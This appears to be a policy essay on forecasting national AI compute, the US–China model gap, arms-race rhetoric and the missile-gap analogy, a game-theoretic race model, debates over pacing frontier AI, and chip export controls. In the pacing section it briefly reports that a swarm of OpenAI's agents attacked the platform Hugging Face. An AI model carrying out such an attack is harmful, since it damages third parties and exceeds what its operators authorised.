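A country whose compute grew at the public-sector rate would have had more than thirty times as much after those six years, but its share would have fallen by two-thirds. A 2019 ranking of supercomputers could have been accurate and still failed as a forecast, because it barely covered companies, which were about to do most of the building. A 2026 ranking could fail too if the next important input is one nobody counts yet. Still, three countries that fell are not a representative sample, and the same ranking would have been right about the United States.

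### Most of the world's compute is new

A country's GDP rarely changes much in a year because most of its buildings, machines and trained workers were there the year before. AI compute grows much faster. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 (Epoch AI).

This growth rate determines how old the world's stock is. If buyers got 100 units of compute in the past year, they got 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167. The past year's chips are 100 of those 167, so 60 percent of the stock is less than a year old. In general:

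share of stock under a year old = 1 − 1 / (yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which would mean two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022 would put that share at 70 percent.

A ranking of countries by compute is mostly a record of who bought chips last year. It can forecast next year's ranking only to the extent that the same buyers keep buying in the same proportions. The H100, the standard unit for measuring compute, is also ageing. The Decoder, using Epoch AI's data, reported that it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative compute about four years after their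 introduction, so a ten-year forecast spans more than two such turnovers.

The stock of AI chips cannot keep growing 2.5 times a year for a decade without an economic upheaval. At that pace it would be about 9,500 times as large in 2036, and today's chips would hardly matter. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, close to 1 percent of world output. Chip sales may already be slowing further, though Epoch AI finds the slowdown statistically insignificant and says it may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

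Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's future in AI, forecasts that yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity will slow from about 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031. The main limit is the supply of chips, especially the number of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The forecast expects about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to draw 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast world total of about 370 gigawatts. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so even after this slowdown, chips already in place then would make up only about 8 percent of the 2031 stock.

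Slower growth would make rankings more useful. If the compute stock grew 1.25 times a year, only 20 percent of it would be under a year old, so shares would change slowly and a country that is behind would need many years of heavier buying to catch up. If growth has slowed by 2031, a compute ranking made that year might predict 2041 much better than one made in 2026 predicts 2036.

The same forecast also shows how much depends on decisions that governments have not yet made. Its default scenario gives Europe about 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031, the same as now, but Europe's share rises to 15 percent if it adopts a much more ambitious policy. The default share for countries outside the United States, China and Europe, about 11 percent, rests partly on nearly 24 gigawatts of announced projects. About a fifth of that is the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati government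 has reportedly been breaking up since the Iranian strikes.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Even a perfect forecast of compute would not be enough to predict who will have the best models. Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones, although the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a country takes a little over two years to increase its stock sevenfold, so Chinese models would be about two years behind if model quality depended only on national compute.

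The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, made one of the most careful estimates. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that spring by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It used a method from school exams, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

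chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A statistical model fitted to all the results gives each AI model a single ability score, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

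On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only about two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on a public maths exam and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI belongs to one of the rival governments, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or not, so private ones are better evidence.

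Even when analysts agree on the scores, they have to decide how to convert a difference in scores into a gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 points out that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models scored 700 in January and 900 in July, and a Chinese model scores 800 in December. The gap is 11 months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, or five months if measured from the July model, which it doesn't match. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 800 in April, for a gap of eight months. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which CAISI also uses.

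Estimates of the gap in percentage terms vary even more. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the average gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year before June, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3 percent.

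One widely quoted gap between a Chinese and an American model grew from three points to 18, mostly because the test changed. In late October, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the top American model, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026) reports that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12th with 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65. No Chinese model was in the top ten.

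祁, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the new index is fairer because it tests whether models can do long, difficult work. That is plausible and agrees with CAISI's results on private tests. But the two scores don't establish a trend. The index now weights four categories equally, as Raschka explains, and different weights would produce a different gap.

The gap is therefore probably wider now than the early-autumn percentages suggested. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the gap at four months for models that anyone can download. In hacking tasks, which both governments care about, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best downloadable model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind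 the best closed ones.

Compute and model quality diverge partly because ideas spread. A company that trains its model later can read published research, copy designs that worked and train on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. It also needs only one good training run, and most of a country's chips do other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran things like advertising and recommendation systems.

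Compute and model capability are also only loosely related among American companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic perhaps a little over a million, while Google's AI laboratory may have had at least as much as OpenAI. A year later Anthropic's model led the Artificial Analysis index, with OpenAI's and Google's three points behind. Anthropic's spending on compute has since been growing faster than OpenAI's, so the gap in compute between them may have narrowed.

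### What could keep a leader in place

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, fill nearly all of the top ten places on the index that 祁 describes. With so few companies to follow, an analyst can foresee the next year or two fairly easily from their contracts, building sites and funding. Much of a country's compute in 2028 depends on orders that companies have already placed, because large data centres take years to build.

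Companies often overtake one another without changing which country leads. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites used by Google, Anthropic and xAI and sites owned by Microsoft and Meta have all held it (Epoch AI). All of these sites are in the United States. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one (Epoch AI).

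A country's AI capability is harder to forecast ten years ahead if it depends on only a few companies. If companies' fortunes vary independently, the average of three varies 58 percent as much as a single company, and the average of 30 only 18 percent as much. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. In 2023, it was safer to forecast that China would have a strong AI company in 2026 than to forecast which company it would be. Chinese companies are not independent of one another, though, since a single policy campaign can hit them all, as the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 did.

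TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and the number of lithography machines limits how many it can make, so a latecomer cannot quickly buy enough to overtake existing customers. This also keeps shares stable in ordinary years, but a war over Taiwan would disrupt the pattern for every country, and trends in the data would not predict it.

Growth among the leading companies will also have to slow. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers have 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the world total, so they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it every year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips annually, from a base of about $1 trillion.

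### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also strengthen a lead by helping to build better AI. If the best models write code and run experiments for the companies that own them, the leader's existing models help it improve faster. Economic growth has no close equivalent, since a rich country's growth normally slows as it runs out of things to copy.

Whether the lead grows depends on how this feedback compares with copying. A simple model treats both as proportional to the size of the gap:

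yearly change in the gap = (feedback rate − copying rate) × gap

If feedback exceeds copying by 0.1 a year, an eight-month gap grows to about 22 months after ten years. If copying exceeds feedback by the same amount, the gap shrinks to about three months. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months in spring 2026, close to Epoch AI's average of seven since 2023, which suggests that feedback and copying have roughly balanced so far. But if progress speeds up, a constant gap in months means a growing gap in ability, because the leader improves more each month.

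祁 suggests that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, may explain why American companies seem to be pulling away. 祁 also says that these companies are restricting distillation, so followers will have to rely more on their own models, data and compute. Together, these changes would raise the feedback rate and lower the copying rate in the equation. But the main evidence that the gap widened comes from the index that changed in October, so the gap may not have widened.

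There is better evidence that AI companies use their own models heavily. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. This measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much faster their research goes. The growth also cannot continue for long, since twelve monthly doublings would multiply usage by 4,096.

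Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take the automation of AI research seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Researchers can check whether code or training runs have become faster, but it is much harder to check whether they have chosen a promising question or interpreted a strange result correctly. Suppose AI does 60 percent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the other 40 percent unchanged. The work then takes 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60 percent instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. A company with somewhat better agents would gain little over its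 rivals until the agents could also do the open-ended work.

The counterargument is that the share of work AI does not speed up keeps shrinking. If it fell from 40 percent to 5, the largest possible speed-up would rise from 2.5 times to 20, and a small lead in agents could become a large lead in models. Kapoor and colleagues' argument would then depend on their other claim, that people and organisations change slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. That claim resembles Ding's view that leadership depends on how widely a country uses a technology. If they are right, a country could have the best models for a decade and still gain less from AI than a rival.

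### When would a challenger draw level?

The share of AI compute that has gone to the United States since 2022 is about 72 percent, and China's is about 10, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. A rival that grows r times as fast as the leader every year closes that gap in:

years to parity = ln(7.2) / ln(r)

If American compute grew 2.5-fold a year and the rival's grew threefold (r = 1.2), the rival would take 10.8 years to catch up.

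Growth advantages rarely last that long, so a more realistic calculation lets the advantage fade. Suppose its logarithm shrinks by a tenth each year. This is an assumption, as AI has no long record from which to estimate a rate. It does mean that about 35 percent of the advantage is left after ten years, close to the persistence coefficients of 0.2 to 0.33 that Pritchett and Summers found between one decade of GDP growth and the next. With this fade, the rival's total gain over all future years is limited:

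ln(1.2) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.182 × 10 = 1.82

Parity needs ln(7.2), or 1.97. The rival gets to about 86 percent of the leader's compute and never draws level.

| Rival's growth relative to the leader's, first year | Years to parity, no fade | Advantage fades by a tenth a year | Advantage fades by a fifth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 10.8 | Never | Never |
| 1.25 times | 8.8 | 20.5 | Never |
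| 1.5 times | 4.9 | 6.3 | 16.3 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Fading matters much more for a slow challenger than for a fast one. If a rival starts out growing at 1.5 times the leader's pace, losing a tenth of its advantage each year delays parity only from about five years to about six, because it closes most of the gap before the advantage fades. The GDP evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of gradual overtaking, but it gives little reason to rule out a sudden surge. Surges do occur in computing, where private AI clusters grew 1.5 times as fast as public ones for about six years.

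The leader is currently pulling further ahead. Five American companies raised their share of the world's compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI), so the ratio of their compute to everyone else's grew about 23 percent a year. Europe 2031 expects China to do better from now on, with its share of the world's compute, measured in gigawatts, rising from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. The ratio of its compute to the rest of the world's would then grow about 7 percent a year. Even if that rate never slowed, closing a sevenfold gap would take nearly 28 years.

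The results also depend on the starting count. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raises China's share from 10 to about 13 percent. With that change, a rival that grows 1.2 times as fast, with that advantage shrinking by a tenth each year, would catch up in about 27 years instead of never.

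## What follows for the claim that countries are in an AI arms race?

People who say that countries are in an AI arms race usually argue that a rival is close behind and growing faster, so it will overtake us unless we hurry. The claim that the rival is close comes from a ranking, and the claim that it will overtake us comes from extrapolation. The argument also relies on two assumptions that no ranking can establish: that coming second would do great harm, and that hurrying would prevent that harm without unacceptable downsides.

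President Trump gave a brief version of the arms race claim in September 2026. When a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He didn't say what the United States leads in or what would count as winning.

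In June 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026, posted by Senator Jim Banks's office). Two months earlier, he had pointed to America's lead in AI computing (The Star, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*, 2026). The United States is about seven times ahead on that measure, so it is a long way from being overtaken.

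Other governments have made similar claims. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In its national AI plan of the same year, China aimed to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026).

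The fullest version of the argument from a company is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China uses them more widely. Yet the compute figures Anthropic cites show China falling further behind, with Huawei estimated to make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that the matter is urgent because Chinese companies stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the outputs of American models, and Washington may fail to stop them. This argument is more defensible than extending a trend line, but it is a forecast about policy, which no ranking can confirm.

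Even people who want America to win disagree about what winning means. At a conference in September 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the country needs a "metric for winning" and chose market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). By that measure, selling American chips to China is a gain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same conference that the lead in chips might be America's only remaining advantage, in which case selling them to China would be a loss.

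### The missile gap

American officials and politicians made a similar argument about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have.

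| Date of the US estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, and analysts knew little about what it was actually building. Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In August 1960 the US Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA expected 150, and the Air Force, which operated America's own ICBMs, expected 200.

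Satellite photographs settled whether the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, the first film returned by a Corona satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, and historians now put the number at about four to six. The United States already had dozens of ICBMs and about 80 missiles on submarines.

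The false estimates had costs, though not all of the American build-up was a mistake. In 1957 a committee appointed by President Eisenhower recommended spending about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. The whole defence budget was then around $40 billion a year. Eisenhower rejected most of this but sped up several missile programmes. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, and in 1961 he raised planned defence spending by about $6 billion, roughly half of it in response to a crisis over Berlin. That February, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters there was no gap. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and passed the United States in ICBMs around 1970.

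McNamara conceded in a 1967 speech that, with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed to build so large an arsenal. It would have built some of those missiles anyway, because the Air Force and Navy had started their programmes before Sputnik. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to build more, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. But the arms race that politicians described in 1960 became much more real after they acted on it.

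An error as large as the missile gap is less likely in AI. The 1958 forecast of Soviet missile numbers was more than ten times too high, while estimates of China's share of the world's compute differ by about a factor of three. Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese companies release, but they could not inspect Soviet missiles. The comparison is closer for unreleased models and planned data centres, where analysts again have to guess from what a country could build.

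### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which better information can make a race more dangerous, contrary to what McNamara's remark suggests. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

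A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum skill level, μ, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. In the Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose.

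Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

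Now suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. It will want to do so only if that is worth more than letting the leader win, which is worth (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore keep the second team from trying by choosing:

s = Δ / e

A leader with a narrow lead has to take large risks to keep it. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take bigger risks because they otherwise have little chance of winning.

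These formulas give the chance of disaster when μ = 2:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. But when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, enmity (e) of 0.5 and importance of skill (μ) of 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 percent when they know only their own.

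A careful ranking of AI developers with an honest error margin probably does less harm than the rumours and boasts that would replace it, since governments and companies will form beliefs about their rivals whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. A perfectly accurate ranking would move the teams from the second row to the third, which seems to count against publishing one, but the model has no row for false beliefs, which caused the trouble in 1960. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.8 and e = 1, so it can choose a safety level of 0.8. If an alarming ranking puts the lead at 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 70 percent.

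The formula s = Δ / e also partly supports the case for a large lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he worried about a race between evenly matched rivals, and Anthropic argues that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to skip safety measures. But the way a country gains its lead can increase its rival's enmity. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.4. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

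The model assumes one race with one winner, while real companies release AI systems every few months and several of them profit. It also covers only information about capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would take in equilibrium, and such an agreement would work better if each side could check the other's precautions. Publishing more about safety practices could therefore reduce the danger even where publishing more about capability would increase it.

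### Is there a race at all?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against race language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). The paper separates the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of running one and of someone winning it. It argues that talk alone can do harm by making governments less willing to cooperate or discuss the risks openly, and by starting the race it describes. The missile gap is good evidence that talk can start a race.

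Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argued that there was little evidence of the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the story of such a race came mostly from the United States. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) similarly says that the race framework hides differences between the two countries' strategies. American companies lead in building larger and more sophisticated models, while China leads in physical AI and relies more on state planning. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejected the idea that China would keep racing and win if America slowed down.

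Others think the competition is real, whatever people call it. JPMorganChase describes AI as "fundamentally a two-country race" and finds America's lead narrower and more fragile than most people assume. It too sees the two governments making different bets, America on having the best models and China on spreading good-enough ones widely. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects a continuing contest. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the race seriously in explaining why China lags in its *AI 2027* scenario, but says it would most like both countries to stop racing and agree on rules.

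The evidence that countries are competing is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state is sprinting to superintelligence. China's government has published target dates for AI leadership, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company is pursuing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. But a company's ambition isn't a government programme, and a model's place on an index doesn't show what its makers or their government intend. Bauschard asks whether a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that the other side can't detect, changes what one country can do to another, which is a better question than who leads.

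### What an uncertain forecast justifies

Suppose a country leads its rival by eight months. If the rival keeps gaining three months a year, as it has recently, the country will be one month behind in three years. If the rival's gains fall to one month a year, the country will still be five months ahead. The second forecast weakens the case for hurrying, but the country must also consider how wrong that forecast could be.

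Suppose also that being overtaken would cost 100 units of harm. Hurrying halves the chance of being overtaken but adds 15 units of expected harm from accidents. Insurance, such as stronger cyber defences, costs 2 units and reduces the harm of being overtaken by a quarter. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the results are:

| Expected lead in three years | Standard deviation | Chance of being overtaken | Net benefit of hurrying | Net benefit of insurance |
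|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 month | 2 months | 69% | +20 | +15 |
| 5 months | 2 months | 0.6% | −15 | −2 |
| 5 months | 6 months | 20% | −5 | +3 |

Hurrying is the better choice only in the first row, where the country trusts the extrapolation. When the rival slows down predictably, neither policy is worthwhile. When the rival probably slows down but might not, only insurance is worthwhile. The wide forecast even puts the chance of the rival ending up more than six months ahead at 3 percent, compared with 0.6 percent under the extrapolation.

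These numbers are invented, and the result in the last row depends on the one for accident risk. If hurrying added less than 10 units of that risk, it would be worthwhile there too. So people who agree about China's growth can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about how dangerous it is to build AI quickly, which no ranking of countries measures.

### The dispute over pacing

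That disagreement became public in September 2026. According to Semafor, Amodei had written in January that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) now called for slower progress, because AI was speeding up the development of better AI and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

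Bauschard reports that, in Amodei's essay, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Any estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models would then determine how much time is available for safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

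If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would allow four 60-day waits or two full 90-day waits. A four-month lead, at the low end of current estimates, would allow two 60-day waits or one 90-day wait. Ordinary disagreement about how to measure the gap could therefore change the number of possible waits by a factor of two.

But the rival's speed partly depends on the leader's. If Chinese companies depend on American models as much as Anthropic says, they would have less to copy when American companies slowed down, and the gap would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Amodei's limit would then be too strict, though it would be about right if Chinese companies relied mainly on their own research.

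Opponents of a slowdown say that any delay helps China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed safety concerns as overblown or self-serving. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that China already leads in models that anyone can download, noting that Alibaba's Qwen was downloaded three billion times in six months. That is a lead in distribution, but it doesn't show that China is about to pass America in the most capable models, the ones Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a commercial race more than a national one, and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slowdown.

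In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) responds to the worry about China by arguing that America's advantage of about nine times as much compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. He adds that nobody can rely on the lead while China might steal the models.

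The national compute ratio may overstate the American advantage if China pools its chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a single Chinese project gathers 10 percent of the world's compute while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and by Parrack's conversion its research would be only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

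Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's plan is too timid. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. If Lifland is right about the years required, it matters little whether the lead is four months or nine, because both are too short.

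An agreement would also have to appeal to the country that the rankings put second. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's first essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC in May that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss safeguards (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Salib (2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*) argues that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which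 requires neither to slow down or accept a place in the ranking.

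## What follows for controls on exporting AI chips?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to limit China's compute. The policy depends on two forecasts: that compute will decide which country has the most capable AI, and that Chinese chip factories will stay behind long enough to matter. If either forecast is wrong, American companies lose sales and the United States gains little.

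McGuire makes a strong version of the first forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving computing power as the only American advantage. The forecast has better evidence for running AI models than for training them. Chinese models trail American ones by only months, despite the large American lead in computing power. But with fewer chips, a country can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents, however good its best model is. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics brief *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, expects this to be a large part of the controls' effect. The gap between the two countries' best models is therefore a poor measure of whether the controls work.

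How long export controls must keep China behind depends on how soon AI becomes transformative. In early 2025 Dario Amodei expected very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, controls that held for a few years would be enough. The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied that if powerful AI takes ten years or more, China will have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have encouraged it to do so. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thought the restrictions would help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term".

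### Four years of changing rules

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and restricted chipmaking equipment. The first limits covered both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed a version for China, the H800, with slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and based them mainly on computing performance.

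In December 2024 the bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It also added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. On January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration told officials on May 13 not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

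Policy on direct sales to China changed just as often. The administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A January 2026 rule put this into effect, together with a 25 percent tariff that works as an export fee because the chips pass through the United States (CNAS, *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy*, 2026). A Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by July 2026 (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

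The latest rule came on November 16, 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The day after the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping its US-approved chips to China and reported $2.4 billion of sales, or about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). In December 2025, McGuire had warned about the consequences if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, about thirty times as many.

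### A country ranking written into law

The January 2025 rule in effect ranked countries and set a chip purchase limit for each rank. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion with the policy researcher Lennart Heim and others, explains how the rule worked.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | The United States and 18 allies, mostly NATO members | None |
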